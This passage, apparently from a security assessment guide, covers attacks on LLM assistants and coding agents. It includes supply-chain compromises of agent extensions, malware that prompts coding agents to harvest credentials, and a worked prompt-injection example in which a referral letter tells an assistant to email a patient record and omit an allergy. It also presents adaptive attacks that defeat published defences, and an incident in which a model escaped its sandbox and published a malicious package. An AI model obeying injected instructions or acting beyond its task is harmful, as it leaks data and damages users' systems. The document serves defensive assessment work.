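An agent can also exceed its scope, as one did in a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that models had reached the real internet during security tests because the isolation had failed. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation and published a malicious package on PyPI. According to Trent, the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. No attacker had hijacked the model. An assessor should therefore check the isolation before giving an agent any dangerous work, rather than rely on the wording of the task to keep the agent within scope.

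### Tampered extensions and plugins

A coding agent is also software that developers install and update, usually with add-ons from several publishers. An attacker who controls the agent or an add-on can reach many developers without causing a model to misread anything. The table compares three attacks with one flaw that researchers demonstrated.

| Case | Type and date | Reach | Harm | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
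| Amazon Q extension | Attack, July 2025 | Nearly a million installations of the extension | None known, because the planted code failed to run | Amazon cancelled the misused credentials and released a clean version |
| Nx packages | Attack, August 2025 | A tool with millions of downloads a week | More than 2,000 stolen credentials | npm removed the bad versions, and Nx changed how it publishes |
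| Plugin4Shell | Demonstration, September 2026 | Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI | Control of the computer in the researchers' tests | Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes before publication; Microsoft and Google had not |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | Attack, October 2026 | Up to 5,000 users | Details of the users' computers sent to the attacker | Cursor removed the extension and rebuilt its marketplace |

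An attacker compromised Amazon's Q extension, starting with a pull request. Amazon's build system held an access token with more permissions than it needed, and the attacker used the token to add a malicious instruction to an official release. The instruction directed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a syntax error by the attacker stopped it from running.

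A month later, attackers stole the credential for publishing Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, and released versions containing malware that looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on each victim's computer. If the malware found one of these AI tools, it prompted it to search for files containing passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted the results in public projects on GitHub. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 different credentials in them. Trent reports that later malware has also altered the settings of Claude Code and other editors so that it runs again at the start of each session. Removing the original package may therefore leave the malware in place.

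A marketplace can pin each plugin to a reviewed version, which is supposed to make plugins safer. The pin is a *commit hash*, a 40-character code that identifies an exact state of the plugin's files. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, found that four coding agents requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's project could give a different version a name that looked just like the pin. The agent would install that version and report that it had installed the reviewed one.

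Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless installed plugin with a malicious one without any action by the user. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the main fix is one line of code that compares the downloaded plugin with the pinned version. Anthropic added a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI added one in Codex 0.146.0. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, so companies that still use it should switch to another tool.

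The attacker must first control the plugin's project, but this may not be very hard. AIR, which sells a plugin scanner, says it previously found takeovers of the projects behind 925 *skills* (small bundles of instructions and scripts for agents), affecting 134,000 agents. Openly malicious skills are less common than some headlines suggest. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical problem, but a larger analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed only 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. A single group had made more than half of those 157.

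The October attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, started with one leaked key. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the company had issued the key to Fireworks AI, a firm that helps it train and run models. The key gave access to old records of agents' work. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), some of those records still contained passwords and keys, which the attackers used to get into more of Cursor's systems. They then placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly on the servers behind Cursor's marketplace, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*.

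The copy was available for about 11 hours on October 29. It sent the attacker each computer's name and public address and the user's email address, then tried to set up remote access. The last step failed on most computers because it needed an administrator's permission. Updating the extension does not remove the settings the malware left behind, so affected users have to clean their computers separately. Cursor says fewer than 0.05% of its users had records exposed. Still, the attack depended on those records, and a company that stores everything its agents read and write should protect that data as carefully as passwords.

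### Sandboxes

A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment, such as a virtual machine, in which an agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer. If the developer in the 0DIN demonstration had opened the project in a sandbox with no passwords and no internet access, the set-up script could not have fetched its commands or found anything valuable to steal. Sandboxes offer protection even if an attack goes undetected, so they are more dependable than instructions to the model.

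Many tasks need the internet, if only to install packages. When OpenAI gave its cloud version of Codex internet access in June 2025, it left access off by default. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* lists the other settings as full access, a list of domains chosen by the user, and a ready-made list for common packages. A short list chosen for each project is usually the best compromise, though an approved domain can still carry stolen data.

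A sandbox also has to cover every tool the agent can use. In the flaw Microsoft found, one tool ran outside the restricted environment that contained another. An agent may also escape the sandbox by writing instructions to a file that ordinary software later carries out. Before version 3.0.0, Cursor could run commands from a project settings file without asking the user, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48124*, and an agent could create such a file. Settings files should therefore be read-only for the agent.

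Even a perfect sandbox on the reviewer's computer would not have stopped the Azure DevOps attack, because the agent did the damage through a service it had permission to use. Narrower permissions could have prevented it. Designs that keep untrusted text from determining the agent's actions would also help, but a coding agent often has to read the project before it can plan its next step.

### Credentials that expire

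An operator can limit the damage from a stolen credential by restricting what it can access and how long it works. A token limited to the project under review would have stopped the Azure DevOps agent from starting a release in another project or reading its pages. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each automated task and an alert when someone uses a key from a new location.

Key expiry matters most for copies that people forget. Most of the records stolen from Cursor dated from 2025, so keys that stopped working after an hour would have been useless to attackers in October 2026. Expiry gives less protection during a live attack, because a hijacked agent can use a valid key immediately. The agent should have no key for actions that cannot be undone, such as releasing software to customers, and should have to request them through a separate system that requires a person's approval.

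Publishers of packages are making the same change. After the attack on Nx, its developers adopted npm's Trusted Publishing, which replaces a permanent publishing password with a short-lived credential tied to a particular project. This improves security, but companies still have to do their own checks on the packages they install. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported in October that a flaw in the system had exposed more than 1,500 packages.

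### Checking dependencies

Developers usually verify a package by recording its exact version and checksum in a *lock file* and refusing anything that does not match. As with a model file, a match does not rule out malicious code that was already in the package when the checksum was recorded. As Plugin4Shell showed, the checksum protects users only if the installer compares it with the package it receives. An assessor can test this by changing one harmless character in a practice package and checking whether the installation stops.

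Waiting before installing new releases is a simple extra protection. The malicious Nx versions were available for a few hours, the Cursor extension for about 11 hours and the package that Mythos 5 published for about one hour. A rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked all three. Amazon's bad release stayed up for nearly a week, so a seven-day wait is safer. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes at a time when attackers are using AI to exploit new flaws faster. A company can let a named person approve such fixes early.

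Waiting to install a new release only helps if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, and it requires switching off automatic updates for extensions and plugins. anoni.net cites the chief technology officer of the security company Phorion as saying that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. Many of the affected users may therefore have done nothing more than leave the editor open. A company can also run its own package registry containing only approved versions and block agents from using public registries. Packages with invented names would then fail to install.

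### Review and the volume of code

Human review is the traditional protection against insecure code, and it can still catch flaws that automated checks miss. But an agent can write code much faster than anyone can read it. Suppose a team's reviewers have a combined two hours a day to read new code. With 1,000 new lines a day, they can spend about seven seconds on each. If agents raise the total to 5,000 lines, the reviewers have less than a second and a half per line.

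When developers use an agent to write more code, the number of serious flaws can increase by a larger factor than the amount of code. If a team makes n changes a day, a share v of them have a serious flaw, and reviewers catch a share c of those flaws, then n × v × (1 − c) flaws get through each day. In a hypothetical team that makes 20 changes a day, with flaws in 10% of them and reviewers who catch 80%, 0.4 flaws get through each day. If an agent raises output to 100 changes a day and halves the flaw rate to 5%, but the hurried reviewers catch only 40%, then 100 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 flaws get through each day. A safer model can therefore leave a company with more vulnerable software if the company uses it to write much more code.

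Reviewers also know less about code they did not write. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment, found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was primitive by current standards, but the overconfidence may well have persisted, since better code gives reviewers fewer obvious reasons to worry. Most of the developers in Anthropic's approval study let a dangerous command through, although a single command is much easier to judge than a long code change.

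A second model can quickly read all the code and will probably find many ordinary flaws. The AI Now attack is a reason not to let it approve changes alone, because text in the code can hijack the reviewing model as well as the model that writes the code. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same flaws.

The team should therefore save reviewers' time for the changes that matter most. Ordinary software can pick out any change that affects logins, permissions, stored secrets, new packages or the release process, and hold it until a named person has read it. It can also reject changes that are too long to review properly, so the agent has to split them up. If the review queue keeps growing, the team should slow the agent down rather than let people approve code they have not read.

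## Choosing an assessment framework

A team deciding which code changes to read first, or which letters an assistant may open, can use frameworks published by security groups, standards bodies and regulators instead of inventing its own method. Some frameworks are lists of threats, some are methods for managing risk, and some are rules for a particular kind of product or organisation. An assessor usually needs more than one, because a list of threats does not cover who should deal with them, and a legal duty to manage risk seldom comes with a description of the attacks.

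### Lists of threats

The best-known list is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition dates from August 2026. OWASP (2026) wrote it for developers, architects and security teams, with attack scenarios and remedies for each risk. An assessor works out where each risk could occur in the tool, then lists the relevant ones with possible remedies. Using the Top 10 is voluntary, although a customer can require it in a contract.

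The ranking below comes from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data gets out through an unauthorised route |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs |
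| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, package or add-on from outside is unsafe |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone has tampered with the training data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests use up computing power or money |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A wrong or incomplete answer looks credible enough to act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Users can extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
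| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The index that finds documents for the model has flaws |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

This list treats the model as a component of an application. For tools in which the model acts by itself, OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. More than 100 contributors worked on it, and a board that included members from NIST and the European Commission evaluated it (OWASP, 2025). The December 2025 edition was still current in late November 2026.

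Several entries in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* match the attacks on coding tools. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities include tampered extensions. Unexpected code execution fits the set-up script that took over a developer's computer, and human-agent trust exploitation fits a harmful request that a hurried programmer approves.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS groups these methods by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting into a system or sending data out of it, which helps an assessor describe an attack as a sequence of steps. It also includes case studies. MITRE keeps adding to the catalogue, so assessors should record which version they used.

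The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is more academic. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. It helps assessors mainly by providing a common vocabulary. For example, a vendor that promises protection against "poisoning" may mean only poisoned training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that an attacker can also poison a document store, a tool's description or an agent's memory.

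ATLAS and the taxonomy are both voluntary. A clinic cannot use either one to determine how likely an attack on its own assistant is, or what to fix first.

### Management frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a method for running an organisation and contains no ranked list of attacks. It has four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible and which policies apply.
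- **Map:** describe the tool, its setting and the people it could harm.
- **Measure:** test and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about them, and keep watching.

A companion document from July 2024, the generative AI profile, adds 12 risks that generative models create or make worse, with suggested actions for each. One is information security, under which the profile mentions indirect prompt injection. An organisation that follows the framework produces documented decisions, but the framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, so two hospitals can follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same tool. NIST is planning a version for critical infrastructure, including healthcare, and released a concept note on April 7, 2026, according to AlgeriaTech News.

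Security teams may get more from *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of AI guidance that NIST published in December 2025 for organisations already using its general Cybersecurity Framework. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft adds considerations for AI to the framework's outcomes. These considerations cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

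NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments", so an assessor can borrow from the draft but has no final text to comply with. Regulators, federal agencies and people suing an organisation could still come to treat the draft as a benchmark for diligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026). NIST is also working on AI additions to its catalogue of security controls, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (NIST, *Comment & Save the Date Now!*).

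Anyone looking for these documents now has to search under two names. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, an executive order of September 29, 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the US executive branch. NIST therefore calls the cybersecurity draft both the Cyber AI Profile and the Cyber SI Profile. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

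ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The organisation writes an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls and audits itself. An outside auditor can then certify the system, and buyers can ask for the certificate. But the certificate covers how a supplier manages AI, within a scope the supplier sets, so a buyer should check that the scope includes the product for sale. Even if it does, the certificate is not evidence that the product resists a particular attack.

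### Rules that depend on the setting

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the suppliers that handle electronic patient data for them. They must analyse the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of this data, reduce those risks to a reasonable level, control access and keep audit records. The rule dates from 2003 and has no requirements specific to language models. In January 2025 the US health department proposed stricter requirements, including a penetration test at least once a year, but these are not binding until the department finalises them. Many consumer health chatbots fall outside HIPAA because no provider or insurer is involved.

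The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. By law, the maker of an internet-connected device must give the agency a plan for handling flaws that emerge after sale and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's guidance on medical device cybersecurity, revised in June 2025, describes the evidence it expects, such as a threat model and test results. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it must satisfy the law another way. An assistant that only drafts notes is often not a medical device, in which case the hospital cannot rely on the FDA to have examined it.

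Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many AI medical devices and emergency triage systems. Providers must make these systems resilient to outsiders who try to alter their use or output. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not name prompt injection, but a letter containing instructions that change a system's summary fits its wording. Most search assistants and coding agents are not high-risk, so Article 15 does not cover them.

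As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to uses the Act itself lists, such as triage, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Because the dates may have changed, a buyer should ask a supplier which version of the text its compliance date comes from.

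NIST's Secure Software Development Framework gives developers voluntary guidance on protecting code, writing it securely and responding to flaws. A 2024 supplement for AI, SP 800-218A, adds practices such as checking training data and protecting a model's weights. The supplement covers developing a model and building it into other software, but not running the finished system. A company could use it to question the vendor of a coding agent, but would need something else to assess what the agent does on a programmer's computer.

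### A life-cycle framework for hospitals

Goh and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for language models in health systems. A model must pass a series of reviews before deployment. Hospital security staff check where the training data and the model came from and test for backdoors, and a clinical governance committee evaluates the model's performance and reasoning. If a model fails, the hospital escalates the failure instead of simply rejecting the model, because a late failure may indicate a sophisticated attack. A model that passes starts with a narrow, clearly defined job.

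Once the model is in use, each request goes through four layers. Software first checks the user's identity and limits the number of requests, then screens the input for signs of attack, then checks that any action is within the model's permissions. Finally, a clinician or administrator approves or rejects high-impact actions. Goh and colleagues turn all this into a 16-item checklist and name who is mainly responsible for each item.

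The framework is more practical than most of the lists because it names who is responsible for what. Oddly, it makes developers alone responsible for screening inputs, including imported notes, even though the hospital decides which documents reach the model. Goh and colleagues also expect tests of clinical reasoning to expose poisoned models, which may work for generally corrupted medical knowledge but probably not for a backdoor with a rare trigger. The article is a viewpoint, and they call the framework conceptual and say it needs validation in real hospitals.

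| Framework | What the assessor gets | Binding? | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications (2026) | Ranked risks with remedies | No | How separate risks combine in one tool |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents (December 2025) | Risks from tools, memory and permissions | No | Models that only answer |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks broken into steps | No | Priorities for a particular tool |
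| NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy (2025) | Common terms for attacks and defences | No | A procedure for assessing a product |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Documented decisions with owners | No | A pass mark |
| NIST cybersecurity profile for AI | AI additions to a security programme | No, still a draft | A final text |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system that auditors can certify | No | Tests of a particular product |
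| HIPAA Security Rule | A risk analysis and safeguards for patient data | Yes, for US providers, insurers and their suppliers | Attacks specific to language models |
| FDA device cybersecurity guidance | Evidence for the agency's review | No, but the law behind it is | Tools that are not medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Evidence of resilience | Yes, for high-risk systems from the applicable date | Most search and coding tools |
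| NIST secure software practices for AI | Development practices to check | No | Running the finished system |
| Goh and colleagues | A 16-item checklist with owners | No | Evidence that it works |

### One referral letter, four frameworks

Suppose a clinic's LLM assistant can read letters and records, write summaries and send email. A letter from another clinic contains a hidden line with instructions to email the patient's record to an outside address and leave a penicillin allergy out of the summary.

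The OWASP lists describe this attack most fully. The hidden line is prompt injection, the unnecessary ability to email strangers is excessive agency, and the leak of the record is sensitive information disclosure. The allergy falls under misinformation, because OWASP includes incomplete information that seems credible enough to influence a decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

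On the agentic list, the attack is an agent goal hijack, which LatticeFlow AI defines broadly enough to include poisoned external data. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* describes how a hijacked goal leads to misused tools, and then to people missing the failure because they trust the agent's confident output. The lists help only if the assessor has noticed that outsiders write the letters. The clinic still has to work out whether its mail server would stop the email, and whose job it is to check.

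The clinic is more likely to settle who does what if it uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under Map, it would record that letters come from outside. Under Measure, it would plant test instructions in practice letters, and under Manage, it would choose a response. Under Govern, it would make someone responsible for each step. But the clinic could do each step properly and still decide that the risk is acceptable, leaving the path from letter to email open.

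The HIPAA Security Rule applies mainly to the stolen record. Emailing it to a stranger breaches confidentiality, so a competent risk analysis would include the email tool, and the clinic would have to limit and log the tool's use. The rule applies less clearly to the missing allergy. HIPAA protects patient data against improper alteration, but the allergy is still in the record and only the summary omits it. A clinic that considers only stored data might never test its summaries.

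Goh and colleagues' workflow could stop the email at several points. Software screens the imported letter, a permission check compares the email with the assistant's permitted tasks, and a clinician has to approve the email if the hospital counts it as high-impact. The summary gets less scrutiny because answers that use no tool skip the approval step and go through a content filter, which seems unlikely to flag a fluent summary with one fact missing. Screening might catch the hidden line, but it would probably miss the kind of persuasive clinical note that Sakib and colleagues tested.

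The omitted allergy is therefore the part most likely to get through, so the clinic still needs the allergy list displayed beside each draft.

### Covering a list and being protected

Critics of checklists worry that a team will deal with every entry and assume the product is safe. In the Azure DevOps, ForcedLeak and Claude Code GitHub Action demonstrations, the product already had a control for the weakness involved, but the control left a gap that an assessor would have missed by checking only whether the control existed.

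Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that defences against single attacks rarely combine into a secure system, and that one name can cover quite different routes of attack. Prompt injection, for example, can come from what users type, a web page or the agent's memory, and a filter on what users type does not stop the other two.

Ranks can also mislead. For the 2026 list, OWASP checked its members' votes against incident records for the first time. Project founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

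Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti accepts this and concludes that the defences are working. But the count would also be low if victims failed to notice injections, or if few criminals used them yet, and reported incidents alone cannot show which explanation is right. Misinformation ranked near the top by incidents but near the bottom in the vote, and it rose only to seventh. A hospital that addressed only the first five entries would overlook this category, which includes the missing allergy.

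The votes and the incidents matched much more closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Both risks are good places to start, and an operator can reduce them by removing access the model does not need.

A completed list also goes out of date. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems' security. Kraishan found that connectors change frequently, which is a more everyday reason to repeat an assessment.

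Lists can still be useful, and OWASP does not present its own as a guarantee. It advises readers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. In September OWASP (2026) also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help operators enforce such limits while an agent is running.

An assessor can get more out of a list by joining its entries into paths. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* does this for a healthcare assistant, using entries from ATLAS and the OWASP list. Each attack becomes a tree with the attacker's goal, such as leaking patient records, at the top. Below it are the conditions the attacker needs and the attack itself, and each defence is attached to the step it makes harder. For the referral letter, the condition is that an outsider's text reaches the assistant, and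 the attack is the hidden order to send the email. Blocking emails to outside addresses would limit the damage even if the assistant obeyed. Many different threats to the healthcare assistant passed through a few shared points, so a hospital with a small budget should defend those first. This result comes from a model of a system, not from observed attacks.

Evidence that using a framework reduces incidents is hard to find. OWASP used incident data to help rank risks, but the data does not show whether organisations that used the list had fewer incidents than others. The 2026 edition had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, which shows only interest. A direct comparison would be difficult because an organisation that adopts a framework usually keeps better logs and so discovers more of its own incidents. For now, a framework is best seen as a way to organise the work. Any protection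 comes from the controls an organisation then applies, so for each entry the assessor should record the path it applies to, the control on that path, and the date and result of the control's last test.

### Combinations for the three settings

An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, the AI Risk Management Framework and the agentic list. An assessor can therefore make one list of findings and translate it when a customer or regulator asks for another format, without repeating the work.

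None of the frameworks compared here is specific to web search. For an assistant that only answers questions, the OWASP list for language model applications is a sensible base, and the assessor should pay particular attention to misinformation. For an AI browser, the assessor should also use the agentic list, and ATLAS can help them work out how an attack would proceed from a web page to the user's accounts. For web search in particular, the assessor should also check how easily an attacker's page can reach the top of the results and whether the agent can carry data from one site to another.

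A hospital should start with its legal requirements. In the United States, these are the HIPAA risk analysis and, if the tool is a medical device, the FDA's requirements. In the EU, they are data protection law, medical device rules where they apply, and Article 15 of the AI Act for high-risk systems. The hospital can then use Goh and colleagues' checklist as a working document, since it already divides tasks between developers, security staff and clinicians. The hospital should add tests for altered summaries, and the agentic list if the tool can change records or send messages.

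For coding tools, the agentic list and NIST's secure software practices work well together. The list covers risks that arise while the agent works, including poisoned packages and stolen permissions, and the NIST practices cover the code it produces. A large company choosing between vendors might also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A small team would probably gain more by spending the same time on a sandbox and short-lived keys.

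## Testing resistance to attack

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act both call for tests against attackers. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report for the technology company Cisco, points out that neither specifies whether the attacker should get one message or a whole conversation. Choices like this can move the result for one model from zero to almost 80%, so an assessor has to make them deliberately and find out how a vendor made them.

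### Designing the test

Suppose the clinic wants to test its assistant for referral letters. The assessor first picks the attacker's goals, such as getting the assistant to email a patient's record to an outsider or leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary. Each goal needs its own definition of success. A program can check whether the assistant tried to email the test address. It can also search summaries for "penicillin", but a person should read some of them because a summary might list penicillin as a treatment and still omit the allergy.

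Many tests use a second language model as the judge, which can make mistakes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring. Grading errors can also distort published figures. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts 63% of the time on a benchmark from Gray Swan. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after the same number of attempts. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected the grading by then, but the two figures may also cover different attacks or settings.

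The assessor then decides where to put the attacker's text and checks that the model reads it. If the assistant never opens page nine of a letter, an injection on that page will fail and make the tool look safer than it is. In its February browser test, Anthropic counted only injections that the model had viewed.

The test should also assume that the attacker knows the product and its defences, because a serious attacker could buy the same assistant and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's parameters, attackers who can see its output scores, and attackers who see only its finished output. Someone who posts a letter to a clinic may not see even the output. One defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked, called MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON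 concludes that they came from an injection. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the second run and 95% when the attacker did.

Finally, the assessor should run the test both with and without safeguards. The result with safeguards is closer to what users will face, and the result without them shows what protection remains if a filter fails. Both runs should include ordinary letters, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking every letter. Anthropic accepted slightly weaker protection to reduce false alarms. Its updated browser safeguards let an attack through in three of 389 scenarios with Opus 4.6, compared with one for the older safeguards, but raised only a fifteenth as many false alarms in real use.

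### Setting and persistence

For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its injections by learning what works. Shade had up to 200 attempts at each goal. These are the results with extended reasoning on.

| Setting | Safeguards | Success on one attempt | Goals achieved within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
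| Graphical interface | On | 9.7% | 57.1% |

In the graphical interface, the agent operates programs on a screen as a person would. The percentages are consistent with 40 coding goals and 14 goals in the graphical interface, so 78.6% is presumably 11 of the 14. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have no reason to expect the result in the graphical interface. Seeing only the rate for one attempt would also lead buyers to greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

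However, a stronger attacker may explain much of the difference between the settings. Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of Shade for the graphical interface because Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning had resisted every attack from the old one. The card mentions no such change for coding. The old version also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning in the graphical interface, even after 200 attempts.

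Later coding results also suggest that the zero result was partly due to a weak attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Shade achieved 23 of 40 coding goals against Opus 4.8, a newer model, with extended reasoning on and safeguards off. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to hijack than Opus 4.6, but Shade had probably improved too.

Anthropic says that real attacks on graphical interfaces would probably succeed less often than those in its tests, because its scenarios were simple and the injections were always easy to find. Real attackers also usually cannot practise on the exact system, and repeated attempts may get them caught. However, a clinic could receive many letters from one attacker without noticing a pattern, so it should not assume that an attacker gets only one try.

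### Why fixed attack sets age

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and makes versions of a product easy to compare. But developers can train a model or tune a filter on well-known attacks, and real attackers will write new ones. An *adaptive* attacker changes its approach in response to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers to test 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their automated attackers repeatedly propose injections, score the model's responses and use the most promising injections to write the next batch. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

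Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a popular test suite for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. The adaptive attack raised the rates above 95% for both. One successful injection presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so repeating the task did not help. A third defence, Meta SecAlign, trains the model on examples of injections, and the attack success rate against it rose from 2% to 96%.

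Filters did little better. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters tested and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine text.

All 12 defences depend on a model or classifier responding correctly to text the attacker wrote, so these results are not evidence against independent boundaries, such as a mail server that blocks outside addresses.

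In part of the study, human attackers together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues concluded that automated attackers could not yet replace people. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red was beating people by a wide margin on its copy of the Arena. A current test should therefore include a strong automated attacker. People are still useful for inventing goals that the program's designers did not think of.

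Zou (2025) points out in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that benchmarks often fix the attacker's goals as well as the attacks. He describes a 2025 competition in which participants got all 50 agents to break their operators' rules. Anthropic used a benchmark based on that competition for several releases, but has now retired it because Claude models score almost perfectly. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its connector test and its search and function-call test for the same reason.

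An old test can still be useful after every good model passes it, because a failure would show that an update has made something worse. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks for this purpose. It also takes half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it did not use to generate training data, which helps show whether a model can resist attacks unlike those it trained on.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

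If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Over 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, but the reported rate was 20.0%.

The gap suggests that the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never in the others. A single attempt then succeeds about 3.1% of the time on average (0.22 × 14%). Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeds in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or about 20% of all scenarios. Many other patterns would also fit, but the results rule out independent attempts with the same chance of success in every scenario.

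Opus 5 provides a clearer case. In the graphical-interface test without safeguards and with extended reasoning, about 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance, Shade should have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all the successes came from one. The average makes the weakness look small and general, but an operator with a task similar to that scenario would face a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt.

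An assessor should therefore ask for results by scenario as well as the average. A clinic may be able to fix a single weak scenario, for example by stopping the assistant from opening links in letters, but an average attack success rate of 0.54% doesn't show which scenario is weak.

Counting attempts also ignores how much computing each one takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models, one breached on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts would score both as 100% vulnerable. They suggest plotting the success rate against the computing power used. Reaching a 50% success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took about 17 times as much computing by searching for a harmful string of tokens as by using ready-made templates. A test limited to attacks that need a lot of computing could make a model look safe when attacks that need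 much less would succeed.

### What zero successes can prove

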